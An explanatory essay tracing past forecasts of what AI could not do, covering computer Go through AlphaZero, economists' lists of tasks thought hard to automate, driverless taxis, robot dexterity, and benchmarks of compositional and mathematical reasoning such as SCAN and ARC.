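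In the 1990s, Go programmers went back to writing human knowledge into their programs. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go contained some 1,100 patterns of stones and 200 strategic ideas, such as "attack a weak group". It was one of the strongest Go programs in the world, yet Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told The New York Times in 1997 that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and thought a program would have to play "smart like a person".

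That made Go look like the better test of intelligence. The newspaper wrote that a win over a human champion would show AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The computer designer Danny Hillis, quoted in *Forget chess* on the chess news site ChessBase, compared chess to a fruit fly for studying logic and suggested that Go might be one for studying intuition. ChessBase doubted this and thought somebody would probably find a number-crunching solution first.

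The next big improvement came from an unexpected kind of number-crunching. From about 2005, programs judged a move by playing it and then finishing the game with random legal moves for both sides, thousands of times, instead of trying to score the position. If the random games after move A ended in a win 73 percent of the time, and those after move B 54 percent, A was probably better. The program then spent more of its time on the promising moves and gradually built a tree of them. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe this method, Monte Carlo tree search, as a triumph of ignorance, because in its basic form it needs only the rules of the game. It brought programs to the level of a strong amateur. By 2014 one of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional who gave it a head start of four stones.

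### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, and then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained it on examples from millions of games that the program had played against itself, each labeled with the winner.

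The two networks deal with the two difficulties of Go separately. If the policy network leaves five plausible moves out of 200, looking 14 moves ahead means about 6 billion positions instead of 10^32. The value network supplies the judgment that nobody had managed to write as a formula. The tree search combines them by repeatedly trying the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

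Here Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) is its probability according to the policy network, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, a move that the policy network rates at 40 percent gets a bonus of 4 if it is untried, but only 0.1 after 39 tries. So the policy network guides the search at first, and the results gradually matter more. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

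According to the University of Alberta's history of computer Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games in 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in 2017.

DeepMind then found that much of the original design was unnecessary. The version it announced in October 2017 used no human games and no random playouts, and one network did both jobs. AlphaZero, which followed in December, dropped the remaining features specific to Go and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. In chess it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

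Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion defeats plain search and that nobody would build a highly general system in the twentieth century. But he believed that the knowledge needed to limit the search had to come from people, and AlphaZero produced its own. He identified a real obstacle but did not foresee how it would be overcome. The same is true of Fotland's view of Go, if "smart like a person" means recognizing patterns rather than following rules that a person could state.

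### What experts expected for Go

Forecasts of when a computer would win at Go varied more than the usual account suggests. In 1997, Hut guessed that it might take a hundred years or longer, but AlphaGo won nineteen years later. Just before the match with Lee Sedol, Cauwet and Teytaud wrote in *Human vs Machine* that the AI world had not expected such progress for about another ten years, which became the usual account.

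| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When a computer would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Perhaps a hundred years, or longer |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Within ten years, by brute force |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | About four years, by extending the trend |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone | "Maybe ten years", given reluctantly |
| 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | "Eventually" |
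| Early 2016 | Jonathan Schaeffer | Perhaps within a year or two, but not in March |

A LessWrong post, *june 2012 0 33 turing award winners predict computers*, describes another forecast, made at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary. A moderator asked an audience that included many Turing Award winners when computers would win at Go, counting down from 90 years in steps of ten. Only one person spoke up for less than ten years, and the others laughed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some people seem to have taken "ten years" to mean "within ten years" and others "about ten years from now", and many never raised a hand. Just before the vote, the chess programming pioneer Ken Thompson had also told the audience how overoptimistic everyone else had been about chess.

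One commenter on the post argued that the date had been predictable. Go programs had been improving by about one handicap stone a year for decades, and in 2012 the best was less than five stones behind the top professionals, so it would take about five years to catch up. The commenter made that calculation after the event, when it was easy to choose the right trend, but Yamashita's earlier calculation was only a year off. Progress then slowed, as Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2014, so anyone updating the estimate about a year before AlphaGo's victory would probably have predicted a later date. In the last weeks before the victory, Go programs were improving quickly again.

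Hsu's forecast is the most instructive because he predicted the date correctly but was wrong about the method. He expected a machine that searched up to a million times faster than Deep Blue, with clever bookkeeping to work out which stones would survive. He correctly identified the two difficulties, the number of moves and the scoring of positions, but did not anticipate that a neural network could learn to handle both. Yamashita extended a curve, so he did not need to know how these difficulties would be overcome.

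### What the victories left missing

Neither victory transferred to other tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues had called the older game programs "idiot savants", and the description still applied. Deep Blue's formula was about chess pieces and useless for anything else. AlphaZero's training method worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the Go network could not play chess. All three games also have features that most work lacks: the rules never change, both players see everything, the result is clear, and a program can practice millions of times without risk.

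Even at Go, programs still lacked an ability that human players have. Davis thought that Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 by stepping back from the game to work out the program's weaknesses, and that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about the importance of this ability even though his prediction had failed. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program built on AlphaZero's methods. He slowly encircled one of its groups while drawing its play elsewhere, a trick that most human players would notice. Pelrine had help from another program that had searched for the weakness, but a person would have adapted after losing that way a few times, and KataGo did not.

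In Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think*, Hofstadter dismisses Deep Blue because it explains nothing about how people play chess. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says. That is a fair complaint about cognitive science, but it does not address his own prediction that a program that good at chess would need general intelligence.

Game research did help make later systems more general, though not in the way Simon and Newell had hoped. Google Research's *AlphaGo*, which announced the victory over Fan Hui, stressed that the program used general machine learning techniques instead of hand-crafted rules. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, hoped to apply these techniques to "important real-world problems", according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. That hope was partly fulfilled. In 2022 DeepMind recast the search for faster ways to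 multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, as a game for one player, and a program based on AlphaZero found several faster than the best known. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo had made famous.

But these successes depend on a reliable way to score each attempt, which the rules of a game provide and most tasks do not. Reasoning models also got most of their breadth from learning to predict text before any reinforcement learning, a stage AlphaZero did not have. Tree search has been harder to carry over to language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried AlphaGo-style search while developing R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, but abandoned it. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and the company could not train a value network good enough to guide the search.

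## The economists' lists of work that could not be automated

Economists studied the limits of machines through the labor market. By 2003 they had good evidence that computers raised the demand for educated workers, but the standard theory didn't explain why. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane looked for the reason in what computers do at work. Their answer implied a forecast that people would keep doing a long list of ordinary tasks.

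### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task routine if people can write down all the rules for doing it, and non-routine if people can do it but can't state the rules. Long multiplication and alphabetizing a list of names are routine, however hard or dull people find them. The three economists proposed that computers replace workers in routine tasks and make them more productive in the problem solving and complex communication that remain. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, points out that most of the models economists built on this idea used a stronger version, in which machines can't do non-routine tasks at all.

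The idea came from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples was driving, because even thorough schooling in the theory of how cars work cannot replace a driver's skill.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) argued that tacit knowledge should stop a computer from doing a task. A computer follows a procedure written by a programmer, who must first understand every step of the task. If people understand the task only tacitly, nobody can supply those steps, however cheap computers become. Autor cites an estimate that the cost of a standard calculation has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did such sums by hand. Yet computers were often less sophisticated than preschool children at organizing a closet.

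The 2003 paper gave driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a check as examples of non-routine tasks. A year later, Levy and Murnane added the most often quoted example, a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. A programmer could fit the truck with a video camera and other sensors, but the turn involves so many factors that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does.

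This is close to the narrower of Dreyfus's two claims, that explicit rules can't cope with open-ended situations. But the economists were more careful than Dreyfus. The 2003 paper said nobody could describe these tasks in rules "at present", and it did not claim that digital computers would never do them.

### Tasks that machines took over anyway

Susskind collected tasks that economists had judged hard to automate and set them beside what happened next.

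| Task | Year of the judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | 2003 | A driverless car of limited ability appeared in 2005 |
| Reading handwriting on a check | 2003 | Software now does this routinely |
| Medical diagnosis | 2003 | By 2017 a program matched dermatologists at spotting cancer in pictures of skin |
| Taking orders and waiting tables | 2013 | Later that year, two US restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying |
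| Identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse | 2015 | An app appeared later that year |

The examples differ in how much of the human job the machine does. A tablet doesn't do a waiter's job, because the customer does the ordering and somebody still has to carry the food. The skin program covers one small part of a doctor's work. Handwriting is the clearest example, because the machine gets the same check as the bank clerk and does the same job.

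Autor and Levy defend their hypothesis by arguing that machines now learn from examples and, in doing so, uncover the rules that people follow without knowing it. If so, reading a check was always a routine task, and it only looked non-routine because the rules were hidden.

Susskind thinks this is only part of the explanation, because a machine can also succeed with rules that no person follows. Deep Blue, for example, used brute-force search. The skin program compared each picture with patterns from 129,450 earlier cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. Google's early driverless car navigated by matching its sensor readings to detailed, hand-prepared maps, and Autor compared it to "a train running on invisible tracks". When a machine works like this, it no longer matters that people can't state their own rules. Part of the mistake was to assume that a machine must work as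 a person does, although the 2003 paper had called this a fallacy in a footnote.

The Go program AlphaGo first learned from the games of strong players, so it may well have absorbed some of their tacit rules. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it can't have got its rules from people. For most systems it is hard to tell whether the rules came from people, because nobody can easily read them out of a trained network.

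Susskind proposes asking instead whether anyone can find a set of rules that lets a machine do the task, whether or not people follow those rules themselves. That is surely the right question, but it is little use for forecasting because it doesn't identify in advance which tasks will pass. To find that out, somebody had to ask engineers what they couldn't automate.

### The 47 percent

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, argued in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that with enough data, machines could already do almost any task, routine or not, unless it ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks".

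Frey and Osborne described three bottlenecks to automation. The first was perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble picking out objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular ones, and noticing and recovering when they dropped something. The second was creative intelligence, which meant producing ideas that are both new and valuable. Programs could easily produce new ideas, but to make them produce valuable ones, people would have to state what they value clearly enough for a programmer to encode it. The third was social intelligence, which covered negotiation, persuasion and care. Machines were bad at recognizing emotions as they occurred, and they lacked the common sense that people use with each other and find difficult to put into words. Frey and Osborne thought all three would probably last another decade or two.

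To turn this into numbers, they used a US government database that rates what each occupation requires. They chose nine ratings that matched the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high. With a group of machine learning researchers, they then picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They marked an occupation 1 if they thought existing equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

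A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, worked out how the marks depended on the nine ratings and extended the pattern to all 702 occupations. It gave each occupation a score f and converted it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means 50 percent, a score of 2 means 88 percent, and a score of −2 means 12 percent. Their classifier, a Gaussian process, allows the ratings to interact. For example, one rating might matter only when another is high.

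Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict their marks for the other half. Over a hundred trials it averaged 0.89, on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. This showed that their marks were consistent with the ratings, but not that the marks were correct, because the check compared the researchers' judgments only with each other.

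Frey and Osborne's best-known result is that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations with a more than 70 percent probability of being automatable, which machines might be able to take over in "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, but similar figures soon circulated as forecasts of job losses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) criticized a news story that said robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. Its chart seemed to show the number of US grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000, although no robots were doing that work and nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could.

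The order in which Frey and Osborne expected the bottlenecks to be overcome matters more here than their 47 percent figure. They predicted a first wave of automation in transport, office support and factory work. A "technological plateau" would follow, during which robots slowly got better at perceiving and handling things. Work that needs creative or social intelligence would be automated last. But language models could soon do much of that work, while robots were still struggling with irregular objects.

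### Creative and social work after language models

In 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what machines would soon do. Ten years earlier, they had written that a computer would need two things to make a subtle joke: a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to measure subtlety. "We now have both," they wrote in 2023. The knowledge came from enormous amounts of text, and the measure came from people who rated the models' answers, so nobody had to define what makes a joke funny.

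They still expected the three bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future, barring major breakthroughs. They granted that AI might take over many remote social tasks, such as telemarketing, but thought that relationships built in person would stay with humans. In creative work they expected AI to recombine what already exists, so it might write another Batman plot but not Ingmar Bergman's *The Seventh Seal*. Their best argument was about Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a urinal from a plumbing store as a work of art. A program improves by getting closer to a goal, and they asked what goal anyone could have set that would have produced Duchamp's urinal. They also suspected that the language models of 2023 were already near the limit of what such models could do.

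The forecast that a lack of social intelligence would block automation has held up poorly for work that consists of text, and it was wrong about conversation. In 2013 Frey and Osborne measured machines' social intelligence partly by a yearly contest in which chat programs tried, and failed, to pass for human. Brooks (2026), generally a severe critic of language models, judges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that chatbots, though inconsistent, have gone "way past the old comparisons". Engineers achieved this by scaling up text prediction and did not have to write down the common sense that Frey and Osborne thought programs would need.

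Two parts of it remain. The first is that some customers and patients will always prefer to deal with a person, which may protect jobs even where machines could do the work. The second is physical care. One of the nine ratings was "assisting and caring for others", and helping a frail person out of bed takes strong, gentle arms as well as tact.

Creative intelligence is harder to score, partly because people disagree about what counts as creative, as Frey and Osborne expected. Their classifier put software engineers among the occupations safest from automation, but they suggested in the text of their paper, more accurately, that computers might soon do much of a software engineer's work. In his review of 2025, Brooks reported rapid improvement in coding assistants and "real progress", though in what he considers a narrow field. Frey and Osborne also thought mathematicians were safe because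 their job includes developing new principles, but AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

Programming and mathematics, like board games but unlike Duchamp's art, have a clear way to score each attempt, because programs can be tested and proofs can be checked. The bottleneck has largely disappeared for work whose results someone can check. Frey and Osborne's argument still holds for work that can be judged only by taste, though hardly anyone has found a fair way to test it.

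### How driving was easier and harder than people thought

In October 2010, six years after Levy and Murnane wrote about the left turn, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Nobody had discovered the set of rules that Levy and Murnane thought a machine would need to make the turn, so they were wrong about what driving required. The cars used lasers, cameras and three-dimensional maps of the road network, and developers collected vast amounts of data on what human drivers did in traffic.

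Many people then concluded that driving was nearly solved. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that machines would soon drive trucks. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

The optimists had underestimated the number of rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, and each happens once in 10 million miles. A car will then encounter one of them about every 1,000 miles. But a company that has driven a million test miles will have seen only about a tenth of the 10,000 kinds, so most of the odd events its cars encounter will be of kinds it has not seen. After 50 million miles it will have seen more than 99 percent of them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a car can drive well on almost every trip and still be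 years away from driving without supervision. Frey and Osborne made the same point in 2023 by asking what a driverless car would do about a snowman in the middle of the road. They concluded that there were too many such events, and expected automation to stay mostly in simpler places like warehouses for the time being.

Brooks gives an example from his own street in San Francisco. A delivery truck was parked on a steep hill with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and an empty car belonging to Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, tried to squeeze past. It apparently hadn't registered the man unloading. Brooks had to make the car back up three times, by walking straight at it, before it turned around. He thinks a remote employee told it to. He writes that any human driver would have understood the situation.

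On December 20, 2025, another rare event overwhelmed Waymo's employees more than its cars. A power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to an employee. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

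Mistakes on the road also have worse consequences than mistakes in a chat window. In 2023 a car from Cruise, the General Motors company that then led the field, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and closed it the following year.

Even so, driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. The newest included Denver, where it often snows, whereas the five cities Waymo served at the end of 2025 get little or no snow. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's taxis drive 50 million miles a quarter without a driver.

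The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year before. From July to September, Waymo recorded 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, including minor contact, its lowest rate in seven quarters. But nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, and the cars had stayed off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Brooks links that pause to safety incidents.

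Competition from Waymo may already be affecting ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that they have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other things also changed in those years.

People still disagree mainly about how much the cars drive themselves. Remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed the remote staff stepped in every few miles. Hubbard's figures suggest they help much less often, with 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or about one every 200 miles. That count includes only stops, so it may leave out advice to moving cars.

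In January 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because people sometimes help the cars and the drop-off points are less flexible than a human driver's. It seems fairer to call the prediction too pessimistic, because a service that gives over a million rides a month with nobody at the wheel is most of what people meant by a driverless taxi in 2018.

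It is still a narrow system, however. Levy and Murnane's bakery driver also carried the bread into the store.

### Moravec's paradox and robot hands

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult-level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution explains it. Animals have been refining their ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and both feel easy to us only because we don't notice the hard part. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it.

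Tacit knowledge, the subject of Polanyi's paradox, can't be the whole reason robots lag behind. Speaking and recognizing faces are tacit skills too, and machines learned both from examples. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. The limit to mental tasks is important because people had already put billions of sentences and photographs online, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel. A video of someone finding a key in a coat pocket, for example, shows the sleeve moving but not what the fingers feel.

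Brooks has made the most useful forecasts about this, because he dated them and has graded them in public every year. He also has a stake in the outcome. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. The table shows four of his predictions from January 2018 and his mid-2026 assessment of each, drawn from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and his January scorecard.

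| Ability | Not before | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy | 2030 | Suction grippers much better, hands with fingers only slightly |
| Getting around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration |
| Physically helping old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
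| Carrying a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |

A prediction that something will not happen before a certain year is fairly safe, because it fails only if the thing happens earlier and is correct even if it never happens. So the table shows that Brooks hasn't been too pessimistic about robots, though he was about taxis. He now thinks he was too optimistic about them, and expects robotic help for the elderly to come long after 2028.

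Robots do plenty of useful work in places that suit them, including vacuuming floors, moving goods around warehouses and picking items out of jumbled piles with suction cups. Humanoid robots can dance and turn somersaults, but Brooks says they do so on hard floors, in routines they have practiced for that setting. According to his January scorecard, they could not get up after a fall without help, their batteries lasted minutes, and a person controlled them remotely whenever companies showed them handling objects in front of an audience. He had seen none do practical work. Some of the companies partly agree. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid robot "that does useful work".

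Many robot companies are betting that learning from examples, which worked for language, will also work for hands. Brooks believes they are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He thinks current training largely ignores weight, inertia and the force of contact. A person carrying several packages, by contrast, props them against a hip or belly and adjusts to their weight. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036, though it may improve markedly before then. He is less confident that learning is the wrong approach altogether, and the success of language models is a good reason to be cautious about that claim.

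Manipulation has remained more of an obstacle than anything else on the economists' lists. In 2013 Frey and Osborne treated it as a single bottleneck with perception, but perception has since improved much more. Cameras and lasers now let a car recognize most of what is on a city street, while a robot still can't reliably help someone out of bed. The robots Frey and Osborne cited as signs of progress included Baxter, a $22,000 machine that a worker could teach by guiding its arms. Brooks's company built it, and sold thousands of Baxters and a sister model before sales ended in 2018.

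Employers can often get around an obstacle to automation by changing the work. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, originally navigated by reading stickers on the floor. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, who carried a ladder and a torch from one gas lamp to the next. Electric lamps made the job so simple that children could do it on their way to school, and later a substation switched on all the lights at once. Changes like these can eliminate a job without making any machine more general.

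## Reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from ARC to olympiad mathematics

Employers can sometimes redesign a job so that a machine doing it never encounters an unfamiliar problem, but a general system would have to handle such problems. For almost forty years, critics have argued that neural networks can't. They say a network recombines pieces of its training data, so it does well on new problems that resemble the old ones but can't reason through those that don't.

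### Fodor, Pylyshyn and the command to jump twice

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the argument its classic form in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique of the theory that the mind works like a neural network. They pointed out that mental abilities come in families, which they called systematicity. Anybody who can understand "John loves the girl", for example, can also understand "the girl loves John". This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and the mind applies the same rules whatever the parts are. A network that stores no structured expressions could learn one of the two sentences without the other. People never do, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind isn't that kind of network.

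They accepted, however, that a network might be the hardware on which a system of symbols and rules runs. If a network passed every test of systematicity, they could reply that it had come to implement the rules, so their claim about minds is hard to test. Others drew an engineering claim from it, that networks trained on examples won't generalize systematically, which is much easier to test.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested it in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). Their test, SCAN, uses a miniature language in which "jump twice and run" means JUMP JUMP RUN. They trained networks on some commands and tested them on others. When they divided the commands at random, the networks got almost everything right. In a harder version, the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training. In another, the networks saw "jump" only by itself in training, but saw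 other verbs in commands like "walk twice", and then had to carry out "jump twice". Someone who knows what "twice" means can do this immediately. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks, the standard type for language at the time, scored 100 percent on the random division and 12.5 percent on the new "jump" commands.

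Lake and Baroni suspected that this weakness helped explain why networks needed so much training data. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed that SCAN didn't always measure the kind of generalization it was meant to. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to infer the command from the actions, models that did well on SCAN didn't necessarily do well on the new version. A different type of network later improved on the SCAN scores, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that its remaining errors weren't systematic, which suggests that it hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

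Researchers then solved SCAN in two ways. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a descendant of GPT-3 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones, and it got at least 99 percent right, even on the longer sequences. The following year Lake and Baroni trained a standard network on a long series of small invented languages to give it practice combining new words, and it made almost no errors on the "jump" commands. Neither solution added a separate system of symbols and rules. The claim that networks could not generalize in this way was accurate for the networks of 2017 but wrong as a forecast of what engineering could achieve.

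### Marcus's wall

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had been making a similar case since the 1990s, broadened it in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Marcus described these systems as outstanding at "interpolating between specific examples they have seen before" but prone to errors on anything new. In one of his examples, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

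The best evidence in the essay came from NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon for each game, so players can't memorize the map. In a 2021 competition, a program built from hand-written rules scored three times as high as the best deep learning entry.

In an essay, Marcus concluded that scaling would not produce real comprehension. The "scaling laws" are observed trends that might stop, and they describe how well a model predicts words. Marcus thought some abilities, including reasoning, were already improving more slowly as models grew. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay explained why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI.

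Marcus's second conclusion was that AI would very likely need something like the symbol manipulation used in algebra, and he wanted hybrid systems that combine it with networks. Someone who knows that x = y + 2 can find x for any y, even a number they have never seen, because the rule doesn't depend on resemblance to earlier examples.

### Chollet's definition and one of his puzzles

SCAN tested whether a network could apply a rule to a new word. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted to test whether a machine could work out a new rule. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero is a fair example, since it needed millions of games to get good at Go. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires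 new skills. Leaving out the technical details, the definition is an average over many tasks:

intelligence ≈ average of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Of two systems that reach the same skill, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to keep the denominator of that fraction small. Its puzzles assume only what young children know about objects, counting and simple geometry. Each has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. In the puzzle below, each digit stands for a color. The small grids at the top are the inputs and the large ones are the outputs.

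```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
8 6              7 9              3 2
6 4              4 3              7 8

8 6 8 6 8 6      7 9 7 9 7 9      ?
6 4 6 4 6 4      4 3 4 3 4 3
6 8 6 8 6 8      9 7 9 7 9 7
4 6 4 6 4 6      3 4 3 4 3 4
8 6 8 6 8 6      7 9 7 9 7 9
6 4 6 4 6 4      4 3 4 3 4 3
```

Each output has room for nine copies of the input. The top two rows and the bottom two rows each contain three unchanged copies. In the first example, the copies in the middle two rows could be mirror images of the input or the input after a quarter turn clockwise, because both give 6 8 over 4 6. The second example shows that they are mirror images, because its middle rows contain 9 7 over 3 4, whereas a quarter turn would give 4 7 over 3 9. So the answer to the test begins with 3 2 3 2 3 2 and 7 8 7 8 7 8, continues with 2 3 2 3 2 3 and 8 7 8 7 8 7, and ends by repeating the first two rows.

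Most people spot this quickly, partly because they see the puzzle as colored squares. Language models usually received it as lines of digits, which makes shapes harder to notice. But that can't be the only reason the models did so badly. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles when researchers asked it directly. The program that won a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as flipping or cropping a grid. In 2024, after four years of scaling, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 percent.

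### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others specialists. Among other things, they forecast AI results on MATH, a set of problems from high-school contests, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

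| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The teams also had to write down their reasons, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects many of them. They concern the arrival of general AI, not these three questions, so they are only indirect evidence of what the forecasters thought would hold back AI in mathematics. The obstacle the teams raised most often is close to Marcus's. Some members of one team expected AI to advance at individual tasks but thought "generalizing may be much more difficult than expected". Another team called current research "a dead end for AGI" and thought AGI would need something better than deep learning. Other teams expected a shortage of training data, since most human behavior has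 never been recorded digitally. Others thought the last 5 percent of the problem would be much harder than the first 95, as Bar-Hillel had argued about translation in 1960.

Some teams disagreed. One pointed to Gato, a single DeepMind network that could do many different tasks. Another observed that AI researchers have a history of naming tasks that seem impossible and then achieving them within a decade or two.

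Many of the superforecasters seem to have missed a recent advance when they first forecast scores on MATH, so a theory about obstacles may not explain their low numbers. In that first round, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score would be above 55 percent in 2024. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached 50.3 percent in the summer of 2022, at about the time they were answering. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group created MATH, reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the final round.

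Minerva's MATH score had surprised nearly everyone. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt describes an earlier contest in which paid forecasters predicted in 2021 that the best MATH score would rise from about 7 percent to 12.7 percent by the following June. Steinhardt had thought this was too optimistic, and at least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what machines could do. But the same forecasters overestimated progress on recognizing images altered to fool the system.

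### How models learned to reason at length

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it can do only a little if it has to answer a long problem immediately. Writing out its working lets it do more calculation the longer the solution is, and it can use the earlier steps to produce the later ones.

In January 2022, two months before Marcus's essay came out, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples in front of each question they gave a language model, which led it to write out its own steps. On grade-school word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from about 18 percent to 57, without any change to its parameters. Minerva also wrote out its steps, answered each question many times, and chose the most common answer.

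Choosing the most common answer helps when the errors are scattered. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives one of dozens of different wrong answers. Any single attempt will probably be wrong, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common among a hundred attempts. But if the model makes the same mistake 50 percent of the time, the most common answer will usually be that mistake.

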